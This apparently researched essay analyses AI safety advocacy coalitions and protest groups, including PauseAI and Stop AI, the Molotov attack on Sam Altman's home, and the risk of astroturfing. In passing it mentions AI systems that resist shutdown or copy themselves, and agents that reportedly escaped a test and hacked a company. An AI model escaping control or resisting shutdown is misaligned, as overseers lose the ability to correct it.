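| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Two, on independent safety standards and on criminal penalties for executives |

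The most demanding of the ten would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and "strong public buy-in". Another would prohibit systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human help or resist shutdown. Companies that hope to automate their own research would find this hard to accept. The text never uses the word "extinction", and the harms named in its requirement to test chatbots before release are mainly psychological, such as suicidal thoughts.

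The signatories span a wide political range. On the right they include Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, and on the left Ralph Nader and the Progressive Democrats of America. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders also signed. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue on which people like Bannon and Nader were "fighting for the same thing". That is fair as a description of the five themes, but few of the principles are specific enough to show whether the two men would support the same law.

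An organisation can sign a statement while committing only loosely to its contents. When the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of unions, signed the principles, it said in a separate statement that it endorsed the five themes and the spirit of the principles, and added eight policies of its own, beginning with stronger labour rights. The Future of Life Institute at first told The Verge that the whole federation had signed, and The Verge had to publish a correction.

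By late November, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed the Declaration, including Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later took charge of Microsoft's AI division. In 2025 he had announced a team there to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may well think that his project meets the conditions for an exception, and the Declaration gives no one the power to decide whether it does.

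### From a statement to an organisation

The institute was also running an advertising campaign called Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. Its website dates the launch to 9 February, before the Declaration came out. Hardin says the advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina were meant to move the debate beyond Washington and Silicon Valley. As a charity, the institute can't endorse candidates, but it could still raise the subject in an election year.

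Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, saw the Declaration as the start of something larger. She told Nguyen that her union might have been able to push for child safety on its own, but that lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and some political opponents joined in. This is a good reason for an alliance on child safety, but it doesn't show that the same partners would use their influence on superintelligence.

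The activity that followed the Declaration was mostly about familiar harms. Five days after it came out, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, told state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions. The campaigning group Ekō, which claims 23 million members, started its own petition supporting the Declaration. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns that AI could "wipe us out", but most of the appeal is about billionaires, surveillance, disinformation, and energy and healthcare bills.

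A standing organisation, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, followed on 15 September (PR Newswire, *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI*, 2026). It has a chief executive, an executive director and a steering committee of five organisations: the Future of Life Institute, the Canadian research institute Mila, the Omidyar Network, Project Liberty and Ergo Impact. The Future of Life Institute convened the New Orleans meeting and wrote the Declaration's preamble, but it now has to agree the agenda with the other four.

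The Coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its five programmes cover policy coordination, open and fair AI systems, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, campaign messages, and markets. None is specifically about catastrophic risk, although policy coordination and international cooperation could easily include it. This is weaker evidence of capture than it looks, because the institute still runs its own campaigns against superintelligence. A better test will come when the Coalition has to choose between two bills.

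### Pacing the Frontier

The Declaration's organisers had kept the AI industry out, and in July 2026 AI company employees published their own letter. Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to back international work on technical methods and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories feared that AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the results. They also wrote that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

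The letter had 1,224 signatories and endorsements from both OpenAI and Anthropic a day after it appeared, when Mowshowitz wrote *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. He credits the letter's wording for this support. The letter asks for preparations, so people who oppose a slowdown now can still sign. It uses "pacing" instead of "pause" or "shutdown" and doesn't spell out that the danger includes extinction. He thinks it would have been hard to say more without losing signatures.

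The letter contains only one request, so it is easier to turn into policy than the Declaration. A government could fund research on how to verify that a rival has stopped a training run, and everyone could see whether it had funded the work. But the request is small enough that OpenAI and Anthropic could endorse it without delaying any product, much as executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction without giving anything up.

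The wording did spread. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on companies and governments to "pace the frontier". NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that he also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The employees may have made this easier by showing their bosses that staff would support it. But by then lawmakers of both parties had responded to Coxon's posts, and the executives had obvious reasons to answer him.

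Employees are useful allies partly because their evidence is hard to get elsewhere and their company needs to keep them. They are poor judges of when to stop if their savings are in the company's shares. A campaign can reduce this problem by asking them to confirm facts and support particular measures, without giving them a say in its other demands.

### Team Human

Team Human, a campaign by online video makers, launched on 3 October 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety. Its statement says that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it, and calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Signatories include Mark Rober, Kurzgesagt and other creators who say they have more than 300 million subscribers between them.

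That figure greatly overstates the campaign's known support. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that it doesn't count separate people or signatures, since one viewer can subscribe to ten channels. Rober alone has 83 million subscribers, more than a quarter of the total. The campaign says it didn't pay creators to sign, but the Center for AI Safety has separately sponsored some of their videos on AI safety. Creators are supposed to label these videos, and the labels are the best defence if an opponent uses the sponsorships to accuse the campaign of astroturfing.

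The creators on Team Human's page *Keep Humans in Control of AI* joined for different reasons. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cites the AI agents that escaped a test and hacked a company, Lindsay Nikole says she signed to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. But the page's only demand is to slow down AI, so Nikole's reason doesn't turn Team Human into an environmental campaign.

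Signatories may still disagree later about what counts as a slowdown. Someone who signed out of concern for the environment might be satisfied if new data centres ran on clean electricity, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control. The campaign has partly dealt with this by saying what it wants governments to do, such as tracking specialised chips and creating an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

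The campaign also has to describe its allies accurately. It says on its page that more than 1,300 AI company employees asked the government to make a slowdown possible. That is true, but a hurried reader could easily think they had asked for the slowdown itself. Diario TI rightly treats the employees' letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence as separate demands, since a person can support one without the other.

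### Does a broad movement forget its aim?

Movement capture happens when new members' aims displace a movement's original aim. Leicht fears that an AI safety movement would end up taking on every cause. Organisers who had recruited people through other grievances would have to keep them happy, and after a few years most members might care more about something other than AI safety.

Alex McCoy, who favours coalitions, replies that people who stay out of them get left out of the laws. Marsha Blackburn's short-lived compromise with Ted Cruz in 2025 supports his point, because it tried to exempt laws protecting children and musicians but not laws on catastrophic risk. If nobody in a negotiation depends on a group, that group can't expect anyone to insist on an exemption for it.

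The history of the American temperance movement gives Leicht some support. Frances Willard, who led the Woman's Christian Temperance Union from 1879, told its members to "do everything", and they also campaigned for votes for women, prison reform and labour laws. The Anti-Saloon League, which began in Ohio in 1893, campaigned only against alcohol and worked with people who disagreed on other issues. It supported any candidate from either party who would vote its way, even if he drank. By 1919 it had helped win a constitutional ban. The League also benefited from the Union's decades of work and from wartime hostility to German-American brewers, so its single focus doesn't fully explain its success.

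The same story also shows that a single-issue group can avoid capture and still hold on to a demand for too long. When Prohibition became unpopular, the League opposed even the return of beer, and in 1933 it lost the whole ban.

The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is a more recent warning. It took on racial justice and other progressive causes, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that it had lost about 60% of the 4 million members and supporters it had counted in 2019. The wider agenda probably explains only part of the decline, since many people had joined to oppose Donald Trump during his first term. The club kept campaigning on the environment, so the added causes seem to have weakened it more than they changed its purpose.

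The best-documented collaboration in AI policy kept its original focus on catastrophic risk. Encode and Economic Security California, a group that campaigns on living costs and corporate power, sponsored both the California bill on catastrophic risks that Newsom vetoed in 2024 and the milder one he signed a year later. Both bills included plans for a public computing cluster, which Economic Security California wanted so that a few companies wouldn't control all the computing power. The cluster was an extra clause in a law that was still mostly about severe risks from the largest models.

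That was an alliance on one bill between small professional organisations. Neither had to merge its members with the other's or take a position on the rest of the other's work. The case supports McCoy's view that coalitions get clauses into laws, but it doesn't test Leicht's fear, because no mass movement was involved.

### When a bill divides the allies

The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 strained this kind of partnership. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls it the most serious AI safety bill yet. The draft would have given the federal testing centre $100 million a year and required developers of the most advanced models to hire licensed auditors. These auditors would have judged whether developers' precautions were adequate for catastrophic risks, as well as whether developers followed their own safety plans.

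In exchange, the deal included the three-year block on state rules about how companies develop AI models, but not on rules about how people use them. The sponsors meant the block to cover only frontier safety, but critics feared it would also override some child-safety laws without an adequate federal replacement. AI safety advocates were divided. Leicht thought the deal was worth taking because it would start building the federal institutions that AI regulation needs, and waiting for a better Congress would lose time.

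A campaign that had worked with bereaved parents would have faced a painful choice. Supporting the bill would have meant giving away protections that its partners had fought for, while opposing it would have meant turning down audits that the campaign had wanted for years. Parents apparently had less to lose from the July version, which covered only the developers of very large models. Still, the June draft shows why partners should discuss possible trades before a legislator offers one. They could agree, for example, that neither will support a bill that removes the other's existing laws, or that each can do so after giving a week's notice. An ally would value the first promise more, but keeping it might have meant losing the audits.

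### Encode and the case for narrow groups

Leicht wants narrow groups instead of one broad movement, and gives Encode as an example. Sneha Revanur founded it in California in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with software-based risk scores for defendants. Voters rejected the measure. Encode then worked on deepfakes and other present harms, and later added catastrophic risk. Leicht fears expansion in the opposite direction, from catastrophic risk to more familiar concerns.

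Encode also fits Leicht's argument that small groups can easily change their demands, since it supported the milder California bill within a year of the veto. A serious mistake by a narrow group also harms the others less than one by a movement's leaders would, because officials don't assume the group speaks for everyone worried about AI.

Narrow groups have less power of their own, though. Encode's petition didn't stop Trahan from introducing her bill, and in the fight over the 2025 ban, Bannon was the one with a large audience to mobilise. Leicht's plan therefore seems to depend on public anger that other people have organised or that has grown on its own. If there isn't enough of that anger, small groups of clever lawyers won't be able to create it.

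Staying narrow doesn't prevent accusations of hidden backing either, and a company can target a small group with few staff more easily than a large one. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode's lawyer Nathan Calvin in its legal fight with Musk, saying it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin replied that Musk didn't fund Encode, and complained that the subpoena also demanded the group's private messages about the California bill.

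### Ethics researchers and the word "safety"

Many people who study bias, surveillance and working conditions want nothing to do with the label "AI safety", partly because of the 2023 pause letter. Its first footnote cited a critique of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who publicly rejected the letter within days. They agreed with a few of its proposals, such as labelling artificial media, but thought it ignored the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They also objected to what they saw as the letter's basis in longtermism, the view that protecting the very distant future is a key moral priority.

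Their refusal to join safety coalitions is partly practical. OpenAI and Anthropic also have departments called "AI safety", so someone who joins a safety coalition may look like a supporter of companies she wants to restrain. The word "safety" also makes harm sound like an accident that better engineering would prevent, whereas a researcher who studies an employer's use of AI to watch its staff thinks the surveillance is deliberate. She may also reasonably suspect that the coalition will use her evidence to make its case and that the money will then go to other people's work.

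Some groups formed coalitions without the label. In 2025, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, announced a People's AI Action Plan in response to Trump's, with a statement about putting the needs of ordinary Americans above corporate profits. The American Federation of Teachers belongs to the coalition behind the plan and also signed the Pro-Human Declaration, so the two camps overlap more than their arguments suggest.

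Others think the division is a mistake. Demand Progress, a campaign group that sent someone to New Orleans, believes that everyone worried about AI, for whatever reason, is on the same side, and that the quarrel hurts both camps. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and has been sceptical of warnings about extinction, signed the Declaration. The organisers probably made it easier for her to sign by calling their movement "pro-human" and putting corporate power near the top of their list.

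Ethics researchers and campaigners on catastrophic risk can work together most easily on measures that both would want anyway. An ethics researcher who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can still support independent audits and legal liability, but she has little reason to help with a treaty to prevent superintelligence. The two groups don't have to agree on how likely extinction is, as long as neither has to say that the other's problem matters more.

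### Becoming one party's issue

Climate change shows how quickly an issue can become partisan. In 1997, Gallup found that about half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Over that period, scientists had become more certain, and voters had learned which party cared about the subject, partly because Al Gore, a former Democratic vice-president, had become its best-known campaigner.

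For AI, the practical harm would be immediate. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto anything they pass until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. So a federal bill that only Democrats support has almost no chance of becoming law for two years. Many people who fear a catastrophe don't think there is time to wait that long, and laws in states with Democratic governments can do only part of what a federal law could.

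AI shows signs of moving in this direction. In the Pew survey, supporters of Democratic candidates were 20 points more likely to call AI very important to their vote. The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that in September Trump called warnings of catastrophe "a hoax", while House Democrats wanted to cancel a recess to pass AI regulations. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said industries could regulate themselves.

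But the parties haven't completely split on AI. The same article reports that John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed making companies build a "kill switch" into their models. Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis have all criticised AI companies from the right. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's show, told Nguyen that people on the right already thought of Musk's Grok as their AI and Anthropic's Claude as the other side's. Allen found the distinction meaningless, though it may matter to voters.

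Unions and ethics researchers make catastrophic AI risk look more like a Democratic issue, and so may donations from AI company employees if most of the money goes to Democratic candidates. Religious groups can have the opposite effect. Bannon's signature on a declaration helps win over some Republicans, but it may do little for those who take their views from Trump, and it will put off some Democrats. Whether conservative signatories keep raising the subject with their own audiences matters more than having a long list with equal numbers from each side.

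One advantage of an alliance on a single request is that the Heritage Foundation and the Progressive Democrats of America can each support outside testing in their own words, without appearing together. Republican and Democratic voters then each hear about it from people they already trust.

Even a proposal from members of both parties may not win bipartisan support. According to Transformer, House Democrats signalled in June that they would strongly oppose the Obernolte–Trahan draft, although Trahan is a Democrat, partly because they didn't want to give Republicans a win before the elections. Many in the party also wanted stronger rules on AI.

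## Managing participants and radical supporters

A think tank with ten staff knows roughly what all ten are saying. A campaign with 10,000 supporters has far more to offer a politician, but it can't control what they post online or how they behave outside a company's office. If one of them does something terrible, journalists will ask the campaign about it.

Organisers can limit this danger by making people accept a demand or a code of conduct before joining, moderating online forums, choosing who speaks for the group, checking the names on open letters, and expelling people. Each of these measures takes work or drives some supporters away.

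### PauseAI's rules and Stop AI's

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, and PauseAI US, a separate American organisation run by Holly Elmore, both campaign for a pause in developing the most powerful AI. PauseAI US accepts people whatever their worry about AI, as long as they support its proposals. This keeps the message consistent, but it screens people only for their goals and not their methods, so it would not exclude someone willing to burn down a data centre to get a pause.

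Protests need rules for how participants behave. Under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct*, participants promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, obey all applicable laws, and report anyone who breaks the code. They also promise not to say things that might damage the movement's reputation, and to prefer "action over doom". PauseAI counts property damage as violence, and its volunteers may not trespass, block gates or chain themselves to doors.

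Many successful movements have been less strict than PauseAI about obeying the law. American civil rights protesters deliberately broke segregation laws, and their arrests won them sympathy. PauseAI gives up that kind of publicity and loses supporters who think lawful protest is too weak a response to the risk of extinction. In return, nervous first-time protesters and cautious legislators risk less by appearing with it.

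The people PauseAI lost include Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to break the law peacefully. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman for *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). The two founded Stop AI in 2024.

Under its founders, Stop AI argued in a published proposal that a small group could stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading the entrances of AI offices and data centres. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* explains that the protesters planned to use a necessity defence in court, arguing that they broke a law to prevent a greater and imminent harm. If they won, they hoped to keep blocking the doors legally. American courts rarely accept this defence from political protesters.

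| | PauseAI | Stop AI, under its founders |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI | A permanent ban, and destruction of existing models at or above GPT-4's level |
| Breaking the law | Forbidden | Barricades and other civil disobedience |
| Violence | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Response to violations | From a reminder to a permanent ban and referral to the authorities | Public condemnation of anyone who turns violent |

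PauseAI and Stop AI both reject violence but give different reasons. PauseAI says that everyone deserves to be safe, including the heads of AI companies. Stop AI's proposal says mainly that violence doesn't work, and cites research that peaceful campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. This practical reason is weaker, because it stops applying once a supporter decides that peaceful protest doesn't work either. The proposal also says that criminal records won't matter "if we're all dead", and that infrastructure collapse would be better than extinction. A reader who accepts all this might wonder why violence is still ruled out.

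### Expulsion and the OpenAI lockdown

In November 2025, Stop AI expelled Kirchner. According to other members, he had argued with them about the wording of material for a demonstration and then demanded access to the group's money. They say Kirchner punched Matthew Hall, the newly elected leader, several times in the head when Hall refused. Hall said that Kirchner apologised the next day but had lost faith in nonviolence.

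The group kept him from accessing the money and told the police. On Friday 21 November, members found his Oakland home unlocked and empty, so they warned the major AI companies. OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to stay inside.

It isn't clear what, if anything, Kirchner had threatened to do. Goldman reports that people who called the police said he had threatened to go to OpenAI offices and "murder people". But Stop AI said in a public statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, that it knew of no specific threat. Techdirt, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI's security team told employees that day it saw no sign of "active threat activity". No attack followed. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman, so he had not answered the accusations in court or in public.

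Expulsion protects a group's reputation but ends its influence over the person it expels. When Elmore removed Kirchner from PauseAI, Kirchner joined Stop AI, which had looser rules, and when Stop AI removed him, he disappeared. Stop AI could hardly have kept him after the alleged assault. Its members' decisions to withhold the money and report their friend to the police probably did the most to protect other people. They could do this because they knew him well enough to notice that he had changed.

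### Moderation and the attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set a gate on fire, but security staff put the fire out and nobody was hurt. Police later arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn the building down. According to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026), prosecutors also say he carried a document that discussed humanity's "impending extinction", encouraged others to continue his work and threatened Altman.

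On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said he was having a mental health crisis and had not wanted to hurt anyone, and the judge ordered a mental health evaluation. Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports that the state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. He also faces federal charges of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and destroying property with explosives, which carries up to 20. When he entered his plea, no court had decided whether he threw the bomb, what he intended or how his mental health affected him.

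Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages there, attended no events and had no role in the group. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and gave him a warning. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group routinely does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them.

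In one message from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* bans threats, but this sentence contains no threat, and a campaigner could use nearly the same words to get people to sign a petition.

Stricter moderation would not have helped much, because dangerous people are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of a forum's 10,000 members is planning an attack. Moderators have a 90% chance of flagging him and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. They would flag about 100 harmless people, so each flag would have less than a 1% chance of being right. If they banned everyone they flagged, the campaign would lose about 100 harmless supporters, and the dangerous one could still carry out his plan. A private conversation is a more sensible response to a flag, although it takes a volunteer's time and some skill.

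Stop AI had a clearer warning. It says Moreno-Gama joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone answered with a firm yes, and he never posted again. The rule kept talk of violence off the forum, but it also kept members from hearing what else he might have said.

Vetting couldn't have caught Moreno-Gama either, because he never went through it. PauseAI's *Organization* describes a one-on-one call with each new volunteer before they join a team, and Elmore says her group vets volunteers too. A campaign could close its forum to strangers, but PauseAI also uses Discord to sign up volunteers.

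### Spokespeople and signatures

A campaign can choose its spokespeople much more carefully than its forum members, but sometimes it chooses badly. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hired John Sherman, a former television producer with a podcast about AI risk, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later. According to Transformer, clips had surfaced of him saying on a podcast that people should respond to the AI race by burning down the companies' labs.

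CAIS said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned it put their lives at risk. He wasn't accused of a crime, and nothing suggests that a listener acted on the remark.

CAIS had little choice, since its staff also have to talk to officials and companies. But it lost someone who had come to the subject as an outsider and knew how to talk to people without technical training, which few researchers can do. People who can speak with emotion on a podcast are also more likely to say something a lawyer would have advised against.

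Open letters have a similar problem with names. The early list of signatories to the 2023 pause letter included forged names, such as that of China's president, Xi Jinping. The Future of Life Institute stopped adding names to the public list while it caught up on checking them. An organiser can avoid this by confirming each prominent name before publication, but this delays the letter and leaves it with fewer names. Confirming a signature also doesn't establish whether the person speaks for her employer, as the confusion over the AFL-CIO and the Pro-Human AI Declaration showed.

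### Why few people march

Most people who agree with a cause never do anything for it. Before a huge Dutch peace demonstration in 1983, Klandermans and Oegema surveyed residents of a community near Amsterdam. About 75% sympathised with the cause, 10% intended to go, and 4% went. Organisers had to reach sympathisers, give them a reason to go, and make sure that work or illness didn't keep them at home.

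PauseAI tries to help people who agree with it take action. After the introductory call, it asks volunteers to help a local group, start one or join a team. One volunteer, replying to the appeal *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, described how a small chapter helps people contact their members of parliament. The chapter shares sample emails, compares the replies and offers to send someone experienced along to the first meeting. The volunteer works in IT and feels unsuited to advocacy by temperament, which suggests that this kind of help can get reluctant people to act. Elmore explains in *AMA: PauseAI US needs money* that PauseAI US runs letter-writing workshops before important votes. The group is active in 20 American cities, according to the volunteer listing *Local Group Leader*.

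Marches have remained small. A Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between "a few dozen and a couple hundred" people, according to Transformer. Elmore has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The protest's demand was also hard to chant, since it asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else paused too. Alex McCoy, a left-wing organiser, told Transformer that hundreds of people will turn out to protest over jobs, children and data centres, but not over extinction.

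Stop AI's proposal aims for 3.5% of the population, a threshold from Erica Chenoweth's research on nonviolent campaigns. In the United States that is about 12 million people, or 60,000 times the size of a 200-person march. Chenoweth has warned against treating the threshold as a law, and it comes mostly from campaigns to bring down governments. Stop AI argues that it still applies because the American government is tyrannical in failing to protect people from AI, but few of the 12 million would accept that argument.

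One person can stage a hunger strike alone. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, according to UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026). Michaël Trazzi, who had been frustrated by a small, brief PauseAI protest, fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Transformer reports that a handful of people took part across the Bay Area, Britain and India, and directed their demands at the companies instead of governments.

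Neither company stopped developing AI. Hunger strikes usually depend on the target fearing blame for a death, as a government does when it holds the striker in prison, but Anthropic could wait for Reichstadter to go home. The strikes did bring press coverage, and Trazzi went on to organise the San Francisco march.

### When a radical flank helps

The most confrontational members of a movement can help or harm its moderates, an influence researchers call the radical flank effect. Radicals can attract attention to a neglected problem and make moderates look reasonable by comparison. But if the public doesn't distinguish between the two groups, it may blame the moderates for what the radicals do.

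Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes, is a favourite example of the benefits of radical groups. Most people disliked the roadblocks, and the group itself said its direct action had failed. But in its research, Social Change Lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. Cathy Rogers, who works with the lab, says that more moderate groups then made progress and won real policy changes. That may be right, but British energy bills were also rising steeply around that time, which gave politicians a strong reason to take an interest in insulation regardless of the protests.

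Experiments can separate the effect of a radical group's tactics from the effect of its aims. In 2022 the sociologists Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two, with 2,772 participants in total, about animal rights and climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, which was always described the same way, and a second group in the same movement, whose tactics and aims varied. People supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates then seemed less radical. A radical aim alone didn't have this effect. If the result applies to AI, Stop AI's barricades help PauseAI more than Stop AI's demand for a permanent ban does.

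A real protest gave a similar result. Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, London's ring road, for several days in November 2022, and Rogers and other researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%, with a larger rise among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. However, the survey had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit was in the news at the same time.

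Radical groups usually lose support because of their tactics. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff reported in 2020, from six experiments with about 3,400 people, that extreme protests reduced support for the movements behind them, even among people who had been sympathetic. These findings are compatible with the others if only the group that used the tactics loses support while a separate group gains it.

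Violence against people is much more likely to hurt everyone in a movement. The political scientist Omar Wasow estimated that violent Black-led protests in the United States in the 1960s moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points in 1968, while nonviolent ones helped the Democrats. This research gives no reason to think the attack on Altman's house helps anyone who wants AI regulation.

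### Can outsiders tell the groups apart?

Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates, as long as the public sees the two as clearly distinct. He doubts this is possible for AI groups that rely on the same funders.

The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman. It also gives policy advice, runs advertising and helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition. An opponent could therefore use the institute's grants to link a street protest to a policy paper. Expert organisations such as RAND and Redwood Research are better protected because their best-known funder, Coefficient Giving, is a different foundation, though people who haven't studied the field would probably miss that distinction.

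The groups are connected through people at least as much as through money. Stop AI's founders came from PauseAI. After the lockdown, PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group's founding, but Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that PauseAI had co-organised a protest the year before with the man at the centre of the threat. Both statements could be true, depending on the dates. Four months later, Elmore and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, both spoke at the San Francisco march, which Stop AI also joined. Speaking at a march doesn't mean endorsing everyone there, but someone who sees only a photograph of it can't tell whether the speakers endorse the other participants.

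The groups' names add to the problem, because "PauseAI", "PauseAI US" and "Stop AI" sound like branches of one organisation. Some commentators called Moreno-Gama a PauseAI activist. So Leicht's condition doesn't currently hold between the protest groups, and holds only weakly between those groups and the non-profits that appear with them. It holds better for a government institute or a large research organisation.

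The attack caused some immediate damage. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she had to spend part of the trip answering questions about a man she didn't know. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports that some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring violence. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI and Stop AI all quickly condemned the attack. Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified, and suggested that a critical magazine profile might have played a part in the attack.

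Lasting damage from the attack is harder to find. Within six months, lawmakers crowded into a meeting with Soares, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for a slower pace. The campaigners might have done even better without the attack, but officials evidently kept listening to them.

### Do warnings of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed these groups for years, thinks they share responsibility, though she doesn't accuse Elmore of advocating violence. She argues that young, anxious people who constantly hear that everyone will soon die may turn to violence without anybody telling them to. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* had drawn a similar lesson from the lockdown.

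She worries that someone who believes an executive is about to kill eight billion people may see hurting him as self-defence. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings were about extinction, and people who knew Kirchner say he often talked about AI killing his sister. But both men had other influences too. Moreno-Gama's lawyer and parents say he was mentally ill, and CNN reports that he had talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive in 2024. Police arrested two other people for shooting at Altman's house within 48 hours of the firebombing. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and the police released them pending investigation.

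PauseAI argues the opposite, that frightened people look for something to do and an organised group gives them something peaceful. Without such groups, it says, desperate people would act alone with nobody to restrain them. Transformer adds that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to many attacks on oil executives. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because climate campaigners seldom say that everyone will be dead within a few years.

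Neither case supports PauseAI's argument very well. Moreno-Gama had found two organised groups, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. Kirchner was not isolated either, since he had founded an organisation and been arrested for its protests. Both men had plenty of lawful outlets. However, Kirchner's case shows a different benefit of organised groups, because members may notice a friend's crisis and warn people. Moreno-Gama had no such friends in either group.

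Both arguments could be right, because a campaign may frighten more people while making each of them less likely to turn violent. If it doubled the number of frightened people and halved the share who became dangerous, violence would stay the same. Two cases are far too few to estimate either effect. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and warns that ignoring their concerns can feed resentment.

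If warnings cause some violence, that is a reason to avoid saying that death is certain, that particular executives are murderers, or that lawful methods have failed, but it isn't a sufficient reason to stay silent about a danger that may be real. After Kirchner left, Hall said he wanted Stop AI to offer a more hopeful message. That also makes sense for recruiting, since people who believe nothing can work have no reason to come to a meeting.

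### Astroturfing and disclosure

Astroturfing discredits a movement by making its supporters look fake, as violence does by making them look dangerous. Leicht worries that paid organising will taint genuine support, a risk he illustrated with the 2025 Senate vote. He says senior Trump administration officials already watch where AI safety money goes and dismiss much of the advice they can trace to the field's major funders.

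Astroturfing deceives people by presenting organised support as spontaneous. Paying organisers isn't astroturfing in itself. Trade unions and churches pay organisers too, and people who travel on a bus hired by a charity may care deeply about the cause. Some evidence suggests that astroturfing also hurts groups that had no part in it. In a survey experiment published in 2023, the sociologists Walker and Le found that people who learned that a community group had secret corporate backing also trusted other advocacy groups less.

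An example with invented numbers shows how hiding a campaign's role can backfire. A senator gets 5,000 calls about an AI bill, 4,000 of them from people recruited by a funded campaign. She assumes that each spontaneous caller represents 20 concerned voters, but counts each recruited caller as one. If the campaign tells her it recruited 4,000 of the callers, she estimates 1,000 × 20 + 4,000 = 24,000 concerned voters. If it hides its role and a reporter exposes it, she can't tell which calls were spontaneous, so she counts every caller as one voter, for a total of 5,000. Her estimate is 19,000 lower than it would have been with disclosure, entirely because she now discounts the 1,000 callers the campaign never contacted.

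Disclosing a group's funding gives opponents a list of donors to attack, as Ted Cruz did with RAND's grants. It also doesn't show whether supporters mean what they say. A group can be open about its funding and still send a senator thousands of identical emails from people who barely read them. Campaigners can better show that support is sincere through letters that constituents write themselves, meetings with people who live in the district, and independent polls, which also count voters whom no organiser has reached.

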